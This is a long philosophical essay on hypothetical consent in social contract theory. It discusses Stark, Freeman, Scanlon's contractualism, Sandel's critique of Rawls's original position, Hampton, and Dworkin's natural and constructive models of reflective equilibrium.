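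Stark defends political contract theories by separating legitimacy from obligation. In her sense, a political principle is legitimate if it is justified, and whether a particular person has to obey it is a separate question. An American can accept that Canada's government is legitimate and yet have no duty to obey its laws on military service. Someone could also accept that the Pope's authority is legitimate and be able to submit to it, but choose not to. Stark concludes that a person can be obliged to obey a principle only if it is legitimate, but that its legitimacy alone does not oblige her. She also concludes that a state may coerce people only if they are obliged to obey.

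Stark thinks hypothetical consent establishes that principles are legitimate, and nothing more. In her view, principles are legitimate because ideal agents would choose them. She thus keeps the voluntarist claim that the choice makes principles correct but drops the claim that it makes them binding.

The obligation to obey must then come from elsewhere. Rawls says people have a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them, whether or not they have agreed to anything. Engelmann takes this duty to hold independently of any agreement, in which case the parties have no part in binding citizens. Stark points out that Rawls argues for the duty on the grounds that the parties would choose it. She sees no problem with this, because the duty is a moral principle and moral principles do not need actual consent.

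On Stark's reading, however, hypothetical consent does help to justify coercion, though indirectly. The man who weeded the garden could likewise argue that ideal agents would choose a duty to pay for useful work, even if nobody had asked for it. The garden's owner could reply that such a duty would be intolerable, since strangers could run up bills for other people. Ideal agents would no doubt reject the duty for this reason, but the owner can give the reason without mentioning them.

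Rawls and Nagel both suggest that hypothetical consent preserves some of the value of taking part voluntarily. Stark partly agrees. She compares two merchants. One sells a product she objects to, because a gang threatens her or because she would otherwise go out of business. The other sells it willingly because she believes in free markets. Citizens who can accept their society's principles for their own sake are like the willing merchant. But having a good reason to do something is different from being willing to do it. If doctors operate on a woman against her will, she has not had the operation voluntarily, however much she needed it. Stark therefore says that contract theorists of this kind offer a non-voluntary account of political authority, and that Rawls and Nagel are somewhat misleading when they suggest otherwise.

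She still has to explain why the choices of ideal agents justify anything. She answers that people need principles they can justify to everyone, and cannot base these on moral views they disagree about. Ideal agents are rational, have believable motives and understand human needs. In some theories they also lack morally irrelevant information. So actual people have reason to adopt whatever ideal agents would choose.

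This shows that an argument from hypothetical consent need not be empty. It leaves open whether the agents' choice gives people this reason or is only evidence that they have it, and Dworkin could accept that it is evidence. Stark clearly intends the choice to be a ground. But her description of the agents fits either view equally well, because clear thinking, good information and freedom from distraction would also make their choice reliable evidence.

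### Agreement as a rule of inference

Samuel Freeman answers Hume in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*. He is prepared to concede that the parties' agreement is not an independent reason for the principles. The reasons are the parties' interests and the ideals that Rawls built into the original position, such as freedom, equality and fairness. But Freeman argues that the agreement organises these reasons and connects them to the principles. He compares this to a proof, where it would be peculiar to complain that the axioms provide all the reasons for the theorem and the rules of inference none, because nobody could prove the theorem without the rules.

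This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the agreement only because it is missing from the list of reasons. Rules of inference are also missing from the list of axioms, and adding them would not help, because one would need further rules to derive the theorem from the longer list.

It is harder to say why we should trust the agreement as we trust a rule of inference. Logicians trust their rules because these never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the premises are about. Freeman would need a similar explanation of why self-interested choice behind a veil leads from good moral reasons to just principles. People who care equally about impartiality dispute that it does, and Harsanyi's impartial choosers settle on utilitarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls at first hoped for a strictly deductive argument, which he called "a kind of moral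 geometry". He later accepted that the argument could not fully reach this ideal, because people must use judgement to weigh indefinitely many considerations.

A proof shows that anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to the theorem, but it does not make the theorem true either. If the parties' agreement works like a rule of inference, it shows people what their own ideals commit them to, as on the articulating version of the cognitive reading. Freeman thinks that even if someone proved the principles without mentioning a contract, Rawls would still value the original position because it helps citizens follow a very complicated argument. That may be a good reason to keep it, but a clear diagram would be valuable in the same way.

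Freeman also reports that Scanlon thinks self-interested choice behind a veil distracts from the real justification of Rawls's principles, which is that people with a sense of justice could reasonably accept them. Rawls replied that people who fully know their situations could agree unanimously on only a few obvious cases. Scanlon nevertheless built his own theory, contractualism, without a veil.

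### Principles no one could reasonably reject

According to Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The principles are meant as terms that well-informed people could agree on without anyone forcing them. The people in this procedure want to be able to justify their actions to one another, and they do not bargain.

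The word "reasonably" is important here. *The Structural Competence of Contractualism* (Paletta, 2014) describes a man who beats his wife and tells her that women need to be kept in line. She has so little self-respect that she accepts this. He has in fact justified his behaviour to her, but he has acted wrongly because she could reasonably reject his justification.

To apply the test, one compares the objections people would have to permitting a kind of act with those they would have to prohibiting it. These are general objections that anyone in a given position would have. In another of Paletta's examples, a man sleeps with the person his best friend is going to marry. He could object that a principle requiring loyalty to friends limits what he can do. But a principle that left loyalty to his discretion would make it hard for anyone to trust a friend, which is a more serious objection.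 No one could reasonably reject the principle of loyalty, so what he did was wrong.

Critics ask why the explanation needs the principle, when it seems enough that the man betrayed his friend and caused him pain. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1990 that torturing babies for fun is wrong because of what it does to the babies. Suikkanen (2005), in *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections*, counts seventeen philosophers who made similar objections after Scanlon's book appeared. McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, give a compact version. Suppose that a principle no one could reasonably reject forbids an act. If nothing further supports the principle, the act is wrong simply because the principle forbids it. If there are reasons for the principle, the act is wrong for those reasons. Either way, reasonable rejection adds nothing, and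 Scanlon has taken the same kind of unnecessary detour that Hume complained of.

Paletta replies that harm alone does not settle whether an act is wrong. If someone betrays a friend to prevent a terrorist attack, the friend may suffer just as much, but the victims of the attack would have a stronger objection to a principle forbidding the betrayal. The critics can accept this and say that the man who slept with his friend's partner acted wrongly because he caused pain that nothing outweighed. They then need an account of what outweighs what, and Scanlon has a distinctive one.

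Scanlon allows people to object to a principle only on their own behalf. Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, recalls Scanlon's example of Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. A utilitarian would let Jones suffer if enough people were watching. In Scanlon's procedure, no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers cannot combine their objections. Suikkanen argues that Scanlon's theory cannot be redundant if restricting people to personal objections changes which acts are wrong.

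Suikkanen is right that this gives the theory content of its own. But someone could hold directly that small pleasures never add up to outweigh severe pain, without thinking that anyone's objections explain why. The restriction also creates a problem, which Parfit illustrates with a choice between energy policies. One policy is slightly better for people now, but greatly lowers the quality of life more than a century later. The choice affects who is later born, so those who live under the worse conditions would not otherwise have existed. Their lives are worth living, and none of them can complain of a burden. Parfit thinks that the policy may still be wrong, and that Scanlon should let people object to an outcome simply because it is bad. If Scanlon did so, the critics could say that the bad outcome already makes the policy wrong, and Suikkanen could no longer answer them by pointing to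 the restriction.

In *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy*, Philip Stratton-Lake argues that the objection does not apply to Scanlon, because Scanlon does not offer his principle as a ground of wrongness. Scanlon claimed in 1998 to be explaining what it is for an act to be wrong, which does not compete with an explanation of what makes it wrong. For example, the birth of his sister's child makes a man an uncle, but being an uncle consists in having a niece or nephew. Similarly, cruelty could make an act wrong even if being wrong consists in being ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject.

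McNaughton and Rawling reply that the difficulty returns when one asks for reasons to avoid wrong acts. Scanlon held that an act's wrongness is itself a sufficient reason not to do it. But the cruelty of torture is already a sufficient reason, and the fact that torture falls under a certain sort of principle does not seem to be another. Stratton-Lake suggests that Scanlon could give up the claim that wrongness is a reason. McNaughton and Rawling think he would then have to say that calling an act wrong only reports that there are sufficient moral reasons against it. In that case, they argue, saying there is sufficient reason not to reject a principle forbidding torture is a long-winded way of saying there is sufficient reason not to torture.

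The two statements are hard to tell apart for torture because every act of torture is terrible. They are easier to tell apart for acts that do damage only when many people do them. One woman taking a short cut across a newly sown lawn leaves no mark, and she may have no reason of her own to go round. But if everyone were allowed to cross, there would be no lawn. The people who want a lawn therefore have a strong objection to permitting the short cut, while she has only a weak objection to prohibiting it. Scanlon's test concerns principles for general use, so it can condemn her short cut even though it harms nobody. The critics may say that her short cut is wrong because it is unfair. But Suikkanen thinks that contractualists can explain unfairness by asking what a person could object to from their own position.

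Scanlon later gave up the claim that wrongness is the same property as being ruled out by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. One problem with the claim, according to Parfit, is that if "wrong" means "ruled out by such a principle", Scanlon's theory says only that acts ruled out in this way are ruled out in this way, which anybody could accept whatever their moral views. Parfit thinks Scanlon should say instead that being ruled out in this way makes an act wrong in other senses, for instance that it is blameworthy or that the person who did it has reason to feel remorse. Being ruled out would then be a higher-level property that makes acts wrong, and properties such as cruelty and disloyalty would come under it. In a 2004 reply that Parfit quotes, Scanlon accepts much of this. On this view, the harm an act causes can make it reasonable to reject a principle permitting the act,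 and this makes the act wrong.

On this version, harm and reasonable rejection both help to make the act wrong. A woman who drives home after four glasses of wine breaks the law both because she drank the wine and because she is over the limit. The limit also explains why someone who drank several pints of beer has committed the same offence, and why a larger person who drank the same wine may not have. Reasonable rejection might likewise explain what torture, infidelity and broken promises have in common. But legislators enacted the limit, so anyone can check that it is part of the law. Scanlon has to show that reasonable objections explain why acts are wrong and don't just accompany their wrongness.

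Cullity and Southwood (2025), in *Contractualism as Meta-Ethics*, distinguish four things a contractualist could mean by an "account of wrongness" once he no longer identifies wrongness with a contractualist property. They find problems with three and develop the fourth, which they think is contractualists' best prospect. But they conclude that even this one does not vindicate Scanlon's claim that acts are wrong because contractualist principles rule them out.

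Success here would do little to help the voluntarist reading. Stark quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who observes that when we ask what people would accept under certain conditions, rather than what they do accept, we turn from their wills to their reasons. Scanlon goes further in this direction than Rawls because he asks what people could reasonably reject, and they may have good reason to reject something they would in fact accept. The woman in Paletta's example agrees with her husband, but he is still wrong to beat her.

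## Sandel's argument that the parties discover rather than choose

Sandel thinks that Rawls also turns from people's wills to their reasons, though without meaning to. Rawls describes the parties as choosing principles and agreeing on them, and Sandel argues that they do neither. Sandel made this argument in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), an attack on the work of Rawls, his colleague at Harvard. *Contract Theory and Justification* is its third chapter. The argument has seven main steps:

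1. An actual contract binds people on two grounds. One is autonomy, because they took on the obligation by their own will. The other is reciprocity, because each gains something from the other and owes something in return.
2. Neither ground makes the terms just. To judge the terms, people need a standard that does not come from the contract.
3. Rawls's contract is hypothetical and its parties are imaginary, so nobody has taken on an obligation or gained anything.
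4. Rawls must therefore rely on the fairness of the situation in which the parties choose. But he designs that situation so that they will want only one set of principles.
5. The veil of ignorance makes the parties identical, which leaves them nothing to bargain over or discuss.
6. "Agreement" can mean settling terms with someone else, or it can mean acknowledging a proposition. Identical parties can agree only in the second sense.
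7. The parties therefore recognise the principles of justice and do not choose them.

Suppose a tourist agrees to pay a boatman fifty times the usual fare because he does not know what it is. The boatman can argue that the tourist owes him because he gave his word and because he got across the river. Either reason can apply without the other. If the tourist changes his mind on the jetty, he has given his word but received nothing. If he crosses without either of them mentioning a fare, he has promised nothing but still owes something for the crossing. Even when he has both promised and crossed, the fare may still be unfair, and judging that requires looking at what the trip costs and what other passengers pay.

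Rawls could accept all of this, because he wants his principles to supply the standard for judging actual bargains. But his contract lacks the two features that gave the tourist's promise its force. Dworkin had objected that nobody ever made Rawls's agreement, and Sandel adds that its supposed parties never existed either.

If Rawls's original position is a case of pure procedural justice, whatever the parties choose is just because they chose it under fair conditions. Sandel objects, as Ungheanu explains in the Romanian article *Despre limitele și insuficiența virtuții justiției*, that the parties may in principle choose anything, but Rawls has placed them so that they cannot help wanting the right principles. Their choice then seems to confirm a result that the design of the situation had already guaranteed.

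The sixth step depends on an ambiguity in the word "agree". When two neighbours agree to split the cost of a fence, their agreement makes each of them owe half. When two surveyors agree that the fence stands a foot over the boundary, their agreement doesn't move the boundary, and either could have reached the same conclusion alone. Sandel thinks that Rawls talks as if the parties were like the neighbours, when their situation only allows them to be like the surveyors. He concludes, in a passage that Ungheanu quotes in English, that what matters is "not what they choose but what they see".

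### Hampton's more modest objection

Two years before Sandel's book appeared, the philosopher Jean Hampton questioned whether Rawls has a contract theory. Her *Contracts and Choices* (1980) contends that a contractual agreement on the two principles does not and should not occur in the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her for a familiar objection. A contract requires each side to give something in return for something, and parties who know nothing about themselves do not know what they have to offer. Since Rawls describes them all in the same way, what he calls their agreement is the rational choice of one person.

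Rawls can concede much of this, since he already allows that one person could decide for all the parties. The principles would still be the ones a rational person would choose under fair conditions, and a constructivist could still say that this makes them just.

Sandel's objection is more serious because he denies that even this one person chooses. If he is right, the theory has no voluntarist element left, and the original position is a way of discovering principles. To reach this conclusion from Hampton's position, he needs the fourth step, that the situation guarantees the outcome. It isn't enough that the parties are identical, since a man alone in a restaurant has nobody to bargain with but can still choose his dinner.

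### The self that chooses and the self that discovers

Sandel uses "voluntarist" and "cognitive" for two accounts of how people come to have their ends, as well as for two ways of arriving at principles of justice. Suppose a Quaker is drafted. On the voluntarist account, his pacifist faith is one of his aims, and he decides how much weight to give it. He would be the same person if he gave it up. On the cognitive account, he works out what to do by asking who he already is, and his faith is part of who he is. He may discover, rather than decide, that he cannot fight.

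On the first account, as Ungheanu explains it, people possess their ends and always stand at some distance from them, so learning about oneself mainly means finding out which desires one has and how strong they are. On the second account, some ends partly make a person who he is, so reflection can change his understanding of himself as well as of what he wants.

Sandel attributes the voluntarist account to Rawls, who writes that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". In his review of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) explains why the account matters to Rawls's theory. If people are above all able to choose their own ends, they need a framework of rights that is neutral between views of the good life, because a government that promoted one view would fail to respect that ability. Sandel objects that we recognise some duties, such as those of religion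 or solidarity, that seem to bind us for reasons unrelated to choice. He thinks these duties are hard to dismiss as confusion, and hard to explain if we are bound only by ties we have chosen.

The contract seems to suit people of this kind, since they would choose their principles of justice as they choose everything else. If Sandel's seven steps are correct, however, Rawls defends a society of choosers by appealing to parties who do not choose its principles. Sandel finds this incoherent, but it is not obviously so. A visitor to a country can find out which side of the road people drive on and still decide where to go. Rawls could similarly say that people discover what justice requires and choose how to live within its limits. To show that Rawls's position is incoherent, Sandel has to argue that what the parties discover is incompatible with the voluntarist account of what people are.

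Sandel argues that the parties discover something about themselves. He writes that the original position involves "the coming to self-awareness of an intersubjective being", meaning a self whose correct description includes more than one human individual. Depending on the circumstances, "we" might refer to a family or a people as more than a list of its members.

Sandel supports this conclusion largely through his discussion of the difference principle earlier in the book. Rawls holds that nobody deserves the talents they are born with, and that society should regard the distribution of talents as a common asset. A gifted surgeon is then something like the custodian of her talents. She may keep what the rules entitle her to, but she has no right to insist on rules that reward surgery. Sandel objects that the people who benefit from her skill seem to be using her as a means to their ends,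 which Rawls criticises utilitarians for allowing. Sandel thinks Rawls can escape the charge only if these people are not simply other people, but belong with the surgeon to a wider community that has a claim on her talents.

This community could not result from the contract. According to Ungheanu, Sandel argues that society's claim on people's talents must come before the contract, because otherwise the parties would be dividing up things that were not theirs to divide. When they acknowledge the difference principle, they are therefore acknowledging a community to which they already belong. This account is closer to the articulating version than to the tracking version, since the parties do not discover a moral truth independent of everyone. It differs from the articulating version because the parties bring to light partly who they are, and belonging to a community may commit someone to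 things he has never been convinced of.

The argument about the surgeon deserves an answer, but the veil of ignorance adds very little to it. Sandel infers a single subject from the fact that the parties are all described in the same way, but this does not follow. A thousand children who do the same sum correctly get the same answer, but they are still separate people. Any evidence for an intersubjective self therefore has to come from the difference principle.

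It is not clear that the difference principle requires a shared identity. The crew of a fishing boat may divide the catch into fixed shares, regardless of who was at the winch when the nets came up, and still think of themselves as separate people who have found fair terms for working together. Sandel could reply that the crew signed on, whereas a surgeon never agreed to share anything. But this only shows that her society needs a justification for its rules. A shared identity is one possible justification, and another is that she owes fair terms to the people whose cooperation makes her career possible.

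Rawls could also lose one of his best arguments if he accepted the wider self. He objects that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, because they set one person's losses against another's gains as a single person might accept a bad year for the sake of several good ones. Michael Rosen observes in *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy*, in a different context, that this objection would fail if we were all really one person. Sandel does not claim that the members of a community merge so completely, but the more closely he joins them to justify sharing their talents, the harder it becomes to explain why one of them should not bear a loss for the good of the whole.

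### Whether an inevitable choice is still a choice

The parties in the original position still choose their principles, even if they have a decisive reason to select them. Sandel's fourth step can make their situation sound like picking from a pack of identical cards, which offers no real choice, but the principles on Rawls's list differ a great deal. The parties are more like a man who may keep one item from a pack in which somebody has replaced a card with a banknote. Everybody can predict that he will take the banknote, and he would be foolish not to, but he still chooses it, and for a good reason. If having a decisive reason prevented people from choosing, they could choose only when it hardly mattered what they took.

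Sandel can give up the claim that the parties make no choice and keep most of his argument. The banknote was worth more than the cards before the man picked it, so his choice shows which item is most valuable without making it so. Likewise, the principles might already be just before the parties choose them, in which case the choice would only be evidence that they are just.

The comparison fails at an important point, however. The man takes the banknote because he sees that it is valuable, but Rawls's parties adopt the principles to serve their own interests, not because they see that the principles are just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties take considerations of justice into account only so far as these affect their own interests. So they recognise that certain principles would serve them best, given how little they know about themselves. People can accept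 this fact about prudence and still disagree about whether the principles are just.

A constructivist can therefore accept that the parties discover the principles rather than choose them. Milo, for instance, could agree that the contractors find out which rules they have most reason to want, and still hold that those rules are correct because the contractors would find this out. Sandel's argument works against the view that an act of will makes principles just, since the parties' wills do so little, but it does not refute the view that the procedure as a whole makes them just. To refute that view, Sandel would need to show that the principles are just independently of what the parties find it rational to want, and the fact that everyone would reach the same result does not show this.

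The fourth step also requires that only one result be possible. If Sen is right that the parties would not reach a determinate choice, they might have to settle on one of several acceptable principles, and their decision would then matter in the way that Sandel denies. The step is also hard to reconcile with another of Sandel's objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him, with Alasdair MacIntyre, among critics who argue that the parties could not choose rationally because they do not know their final ends or the value of community to them. If they know so little, it would be surprising if they were all driven to the same principles.

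The encyclopedia answers that the parties can still choose sensibly because they know they will need primary goods. This reasonably answers the complaint that the parties know too little, but it also strengthens Sandel's fourth step, because it explains how people who do not know their own aims could all reach the same conclusion. Sandel's objection about discovery is the better of his two.

### Whether the strains of commitment restore an agreement

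Rawls's defenders reply to both Hampton and Sandel by appealing to what Rawls calls the strains of commitment. The parties must choose principles for a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles, the main institutions carry them out, and people want to comply from a sense of justice. Each party must sincerely believe that he will be able to accept the principles and live by them, whatever position he turns out to occupy. The agreement is also final, so nobody can plan to take a risk now and renegotiate if he is unlucky.

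Rawls uses this to argue against utilitarianism. Someone at the bottom of a utilitarian society might have to give up his prospects so that people already better off could have more. Rawls thinks few could do this willingly and without resentment, so a party who promised to do it might be unable to keep the promise. His own two principles protect everyone's basic liberties and needs, which makes them much easier to honour.

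The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the parties do exchange something. Each commits to uphold the principles on condition that the others do too, and gains their commitment in return. On this view, an agreement can be genuine even if no one haggled over its terms.

People in identical positions can settle terms with one another, particularly when they expect their positions to differ later, so Sandel's sixth step does not seem to follow. Suppose three sisters agree to draw straws to decide which of them will move home to look after their mother. Before the draw, their positions are the same and they have nothing to bargain about. One of them might have thought of drawing straws by herself, but she could not have bound the other two. Each sister gives her word to the others, so whoever draws the short straw would break a promise to them if she left.

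But only part of the argument from the strains of commitment requires more than one person. A man taking out a mortgage should ask whether he could keep up the payments if he lost his job, and he can ask this alone. A single chooser behind the veil could similarly reject utilitarian principles because he might find them unbearable. The exchange of commitments does require several people, but Rawls's case against utilitarianism seems to depend mainly on how hard its principles would be to live with. Hampton could accept that case and still say that the principles come from a rational choice rather than a contract.

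The reply also does not affect Sandel's first three steps. The sister who draws the short straw has an obligation because she actually agreed, whereas no citizen has ever agreed to anything in the original position. Even an actual agreement to draw straws might be unjust, for instance if one sister had a newborn baby and had felt unable to object. So the strains of commitment may restore an agreement to Rawls's account, but they do not show that the agreement makes its terms just.

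The encyclopedia explains better why Rawls wants the agreement. He models it on how citizens of a well-ordered society would accept their principles in real life, each knowing that the others accept them too. There are in effect two social contracts, one between imaginary parties and one between citizens, and the first has to be an agreement because it represents the second. This gives Rawls a reason to keep the language of contract. It also makes the justification depend on what real people could accept, which we can study directly by asking how they would respond to living under different principles.

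### Whether Sandel mistakes the parties for people

Many of Rawls's defenders think Sandel misunderstands what the parties are for. Barman and Panda (2025), for example, argue in *Reassessing the Self* that Sandel conflates Rawls's account of actual moral persons with the hypothetical figures in the original position. Rawls takes away the parties' attachments so that they will choose fairly, which doesn't imply that he thinks human beings have no deep attachments or could do without them.

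Barman and Panda draw on several earlier replies. C. Edwin Baker wrote in 1985 that Rawls uses a limited conception of the person for a limited purpose, which is to express the idea that many facts about who we are should not affect the basic principles of justice. Will Kymlicka thinks communitarian critics confuse a method of abstraction with a theory of what individuals are. Richard Rorty also takes Rawls to be redescribing the self to serve liberal politics, without trying to say what lies beneath it.

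Rosen defends Rawls by returning to the sentence about the self being prior to its ends. It comes at the end of an argument against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the one dominant end in life. Sandel quotes the passage but leaves out Rawls's next sentence, "There is no way to get beyond deliberative rationality." Elsewhere in the book, Rawls says that we choose between our possible future desires in the light of the desires we have now. On Rosen's reading, a person cannot step outside all her aims at once, but no single set of them permanently defines who she is. Rawls's position would then fall between Kant's pure chooser and a self that is nothing more than its current desires.

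Rosen's interpretation is convincing, and it makes Rawls's view of persons much less strange. A woman who leaves law to become a nurse does so because of other things she already cares about. Sandel's Quaker also fits this view fairly well, since Rawls does not have to say that the man could drop his faith as easily as a hobby.

Still, the charge of confusion affects Sandel's argument about the contract less than one might expect. Barman and Panda discuss his account of the self, not that argument. Its third, fifth and sixth steps concern features that Rawls does give the parties. If the parties are imaginary and identical, that is a fact about Rawls's procedure, whatever he thinks about real people. If Sandel goes wrong, it is in treating what happens among the parties as a discovery about us.

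Sandel could be right that Rawls's original position is a means of discovery but wrong that the parties make the discovery. The parties may simply choose what is best for themselves, while the people who imagine them discover something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the original position as "a device for discovery and justification", and we are the ones who use that device. Similarly, an architect may put plastic figures in a model of a concert hall to find out whether people at the back will be able to see the stage, although the figures themselves see nothing.

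Sandel writes in the review that for Rawls's way of thinking about justice to carry any weight, the design of the original position has to reflect something about the people we are, or would be in a just society. Similarly, the figures in an architect's model of a concert hall can be plastic, but they have to be the right height for the model's scale, or she will learn nothing about the hall. If Rawls leaves out people's moral and religious convictions, he has to explain why those convictions are irrelevant to justice, and saying that the parties are only hypothetical doesn't explain it.

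According to Barman and Panda, Wanpat Yongmevittaya defends Sandel against the charge of confusion. On his account, Sandel's complaint is about moral reasoning, not about whether Rawls describes society accurately. Sandel argues that a model of people as choosers of their ends cannot explain obligations they did not choose.

### Sandel's answer in 1998

The second edition of Sandel's book, published in 1998, added a preface and a final chapter but left the text between them unchanged. According to Rosen, Sandel has not taken back his original argument. He thinks that Rawls has retreated from it.

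In the preface, Sandel objects to being called a "communitarian". He agrees with Rawls that rights matter and does not think a community's prevailing values settle what is just. He and Rawls disagree about whether anyone can identify and justify rights without relying on a particular view of the good life.

The new chapter responds to Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) and follows the same line as Sandel's review. Rawls now says that his theory does not depend on any philosophical account of the self, and that citizens should think of themselves as free of prior commitments only for political purposes. At home or in church, they may be unable to imagine themselves without their faith or loyalties. He attributes this separation between the citizen and the whole person to the special nature of democratic political culture, where people disagree deeply about religion and morality and do not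 expect the state to enforce their own views.

Sandel accepts that this frees Rawls from disputes about the nature of the self, but asks why people should set aside their deepest convictions when they think about justice. In his view, Rawls has kept the unencumbered self and confined it to politics. A citizen who believes that God has forbidden something may bring that belief into public life, but politically it counts as just another preference. Ungheanu adds that Rawls assumes reasonable people can agree on principles of justice while continuing to disagree about the good life, although disputes about justice often seem equally deep.

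Sandel's main historical example is the argument over slavery between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas in 1858. Douglas wanted national policy to be neutral on whether slavery was wrong, because he thought Americans would never agree about it. Sandel asks how a political liberal, who also sets disputed moral questions aside for the sake of agreement, can avoid siding with Douglas. Rawls's obvious answer is that slavery is incompatible with thinking of citizens as free and equal. Sandel replies that this view of citizens was much less obviously part of American political culture in 1858 than it is now. If Rawls's parties help people discover only what is implicit in their existing culture, some of Douglas's contemporaries could have used the same method and found nothing against slavery.

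## The case that the procedure works out convictions we already hold

Sandel's argument about slavery assumes that Rawls's procedure starts from convictions that people in a society already have. *A Theory of Justice* supports this assumption, since Rawls defends the original position by appealing to conditions that "we do in fact accept" or could be persuaded to accept. He describes this as arguing from weak, widely accepted premises to more specific conclusions. Each condition should seem natural, and some may seem trivial, but he hopes that together they considerably narrow the choice of principles. Ideally only one set of principles would remain, though he would be satisfied with a ranking of the main traditional theories.

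On the articulating version of the cognitive reading, the original position only has to work out what our convictions about fairness imply. If a will divides an estate by a complicated formula, the executor uses arithmetic to work out each grandchild's share, but each grandchild is entitled to her share because of the will. Defenders of this version think the parties' choice plays the role of the arithmetic, and our convictions play the role of the will. They can therefore agree with Dworkin that a hypothetical agreement has no force of its own.

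### A device of representation

Rawls (1985), in *Justice as Fairness*, states this view most clearly. He credits Dworkin with asking what significance the original position can have if hypothetical agreements do not bind anyone, and answers that it is a "device of representation". Each feature of the parties' situation stands for something we accept about how to argue for principles of justice. For example, Rawls assumes we believe that a person's social position is no good reason for her, or for anyone else, to accept principles that favour people in that position. He represents this conviction by not letting the parties know their social positions.

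The principles the parties would adopt are then the ones we regard, "here and now", as fair and supported by the best reasons. Rawls says the device can help us "work out what we now think". He adds, against critics like Sandel, that reasoning in this way does not commit us to any theory of the self, just as playing Monopoly does not commit players to believing they are landlords.

Rawls looks for the starting convictions in the public culture of a constitutional democracy, meaning its institutions and the traditions of interpreting them. Some of these convictions are settled. Hardly anyone now defends religious persecution openly, and nobody is willing to defend slavery. But Rawls admits that the same culture may be "of two minds" about how institutions should combine liberty with equality, so a list of what citizens believe would only reproduce their disagreement. He therefore tries to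 organise their beliefs around a more basic idea that he also finds in the culture, which is that society is a fair system of cooperation between free and equal persons. Familiar ideas may then fit together in a way that nobody had noticed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls distinguishes three points of view: those of the parties, of the citizens of a well-ordered society, and of "you and me", who live in actual societies and have to judge whether the whole theory fits our considered convictions. The articulating version concerns only the third point of view, because the procedure works out our convictions.

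The distinction also suggests a reply to Dworkin's doubt about what the original position could add to principles that already fit our convictions. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls once said that reflective equilibrium "works through the original position". We might find principles that match our judgements about slavery, toleration and so on, much as one can draw a curve through any scatter of points. But Rawls also requires that people would choose these principles under conditions we consider fair, so our convictions about how to choose principles bear on our convictions about what is just.

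In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls called his view political constructivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024), he holds that we construct only the principles of justice, and that we lay out the procedure from conceptions of the person and of society, principles of practical reason, and the public role that a conception of justice has to play. He also weakens his 1980 claim that there are no reasons of justice apart from the procedure. He says that a judgement is correct because it results from the procedure, properly carried out, and leaves open whether anything else also makes it correct. Someone who believes that justice comes from God can accept this.

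Political constructivism fits the articulating version only in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that political constructivism aims to explain what makes institutions just or unjust, not what justifies our beliefs about them, and compares constructed principles to speed limits, which motorists accept because of where they come from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Constructivism* describes a process that "confers moral authority on the resulting principles". Both descriptions suggest that the procedure grounds the principles. But Rawls says that the conceptions of the person and of society from which the procedure starts are implicit in democratic culture, so the articulating version is at least a good account of those conceptions. His formulation "correct because it issues from the procedure" favours the view that the principles get authority from the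 procedure, while "what we now think" favours the view that they only inherit the authority the conceptions already had.

### Two ways to fit an animal to a pile of bones

In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin asks what could justify adjusting convictions and principles to each other, and he describes two models. On the natural model, principles of justice describe an objective moral reality, and our intuitions are observations of it. A philosopher then resembles a natural historian who finds some bones and works out the shape of the animal they came from. On the constructive model, she resembles a sculptor who finds a pile of bones and carves the animal that fits them best, without assuming that any such animal ever lived.

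Dworkin compares the sculptor's work to that of a judge. Suppose someone claims damages for an invasion of privacy, and no court has ever recognised a right to privacy. The judge looks for principles that would justify the earlier decisions and also decide the new case. She takes account of those decisions because she has a responsibility to be consistent with them, not because she treats them as glimpses of a moral truth.

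The models have different implications for an official who cannot reconcile his convictions. Dworkin imagines one who thinks it unjust to punish attempted murder as severely as murder, but who also thinks that guilt depends only on intention, which may be the same in both cases. On the natural model, he should keep following his intuition about punishment and trust that some principle he has not found will reconcile his convictions, just as astronomers keep clear observations they cannot yet explain. On the constructive model, he must give the intuition up, even if he hopes to find such a principle one day. Dworkin thinks it unfair for officials to use their power over others unless they act on a public theory that others can test and use to predict their decisions. An official who appeals to an intuition he cannot explain may be hiding prejudice or self-interest.

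Dworkin argues that only the constructive model suits reflective equilibrium, which allows us to drop a conviction because it does not fit. On the natural model, he says, dropping it would be like a naturalist rubbing out inconvenient footprints. A physicist can dismiss the water she seems to see in the desert because the laws of optics explain the mirage. But someone who sets aside his sense that slavery would be wrong even if it were useful, only because his other convictions are utilitarian, has not explained why he has that sense.

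This criticism of the natural model is too strong. A woman who clearly remembers posting a letter, and then finds it in her coat pocket, will conclude that she did not post it, even though she may have no theory of how memory fails and the memory may remain as vivid as before. In the same way, someone who believes in an independent moral reality can distrust one intuition because many others count against it.

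Dworkin's other arguments are stronger. Rawls compares only a short list of theories, which may leave out the best one. He also builds on whatever convictions a group shares, so different groups may reach different results. If intuitions are observations, a group that counts only the shared ones is throwing away evidence. But a community may reasonably limit itself to a short list and to shared convictions if it wants a public programme its members can follow now.

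The constructive model is close to the articulating version because it starts from sincere convictions without taking a position on whether they are true. It adds a moral reason to make those convictions consistent, which applies most clearly to people in power. A private citizen who finds that two of her convictions conflict may reasonably keep believing both for a while.

### The right behind the contract

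Before reading Rawls, hardly anyone thought that principles are acceptable only if people in the original position would choose them. The original position is therefore not one of the ordinary convictions that the theory organises. Dworkin calls it a "halfway point" in a longer argument and tries to identify where that argument begins.

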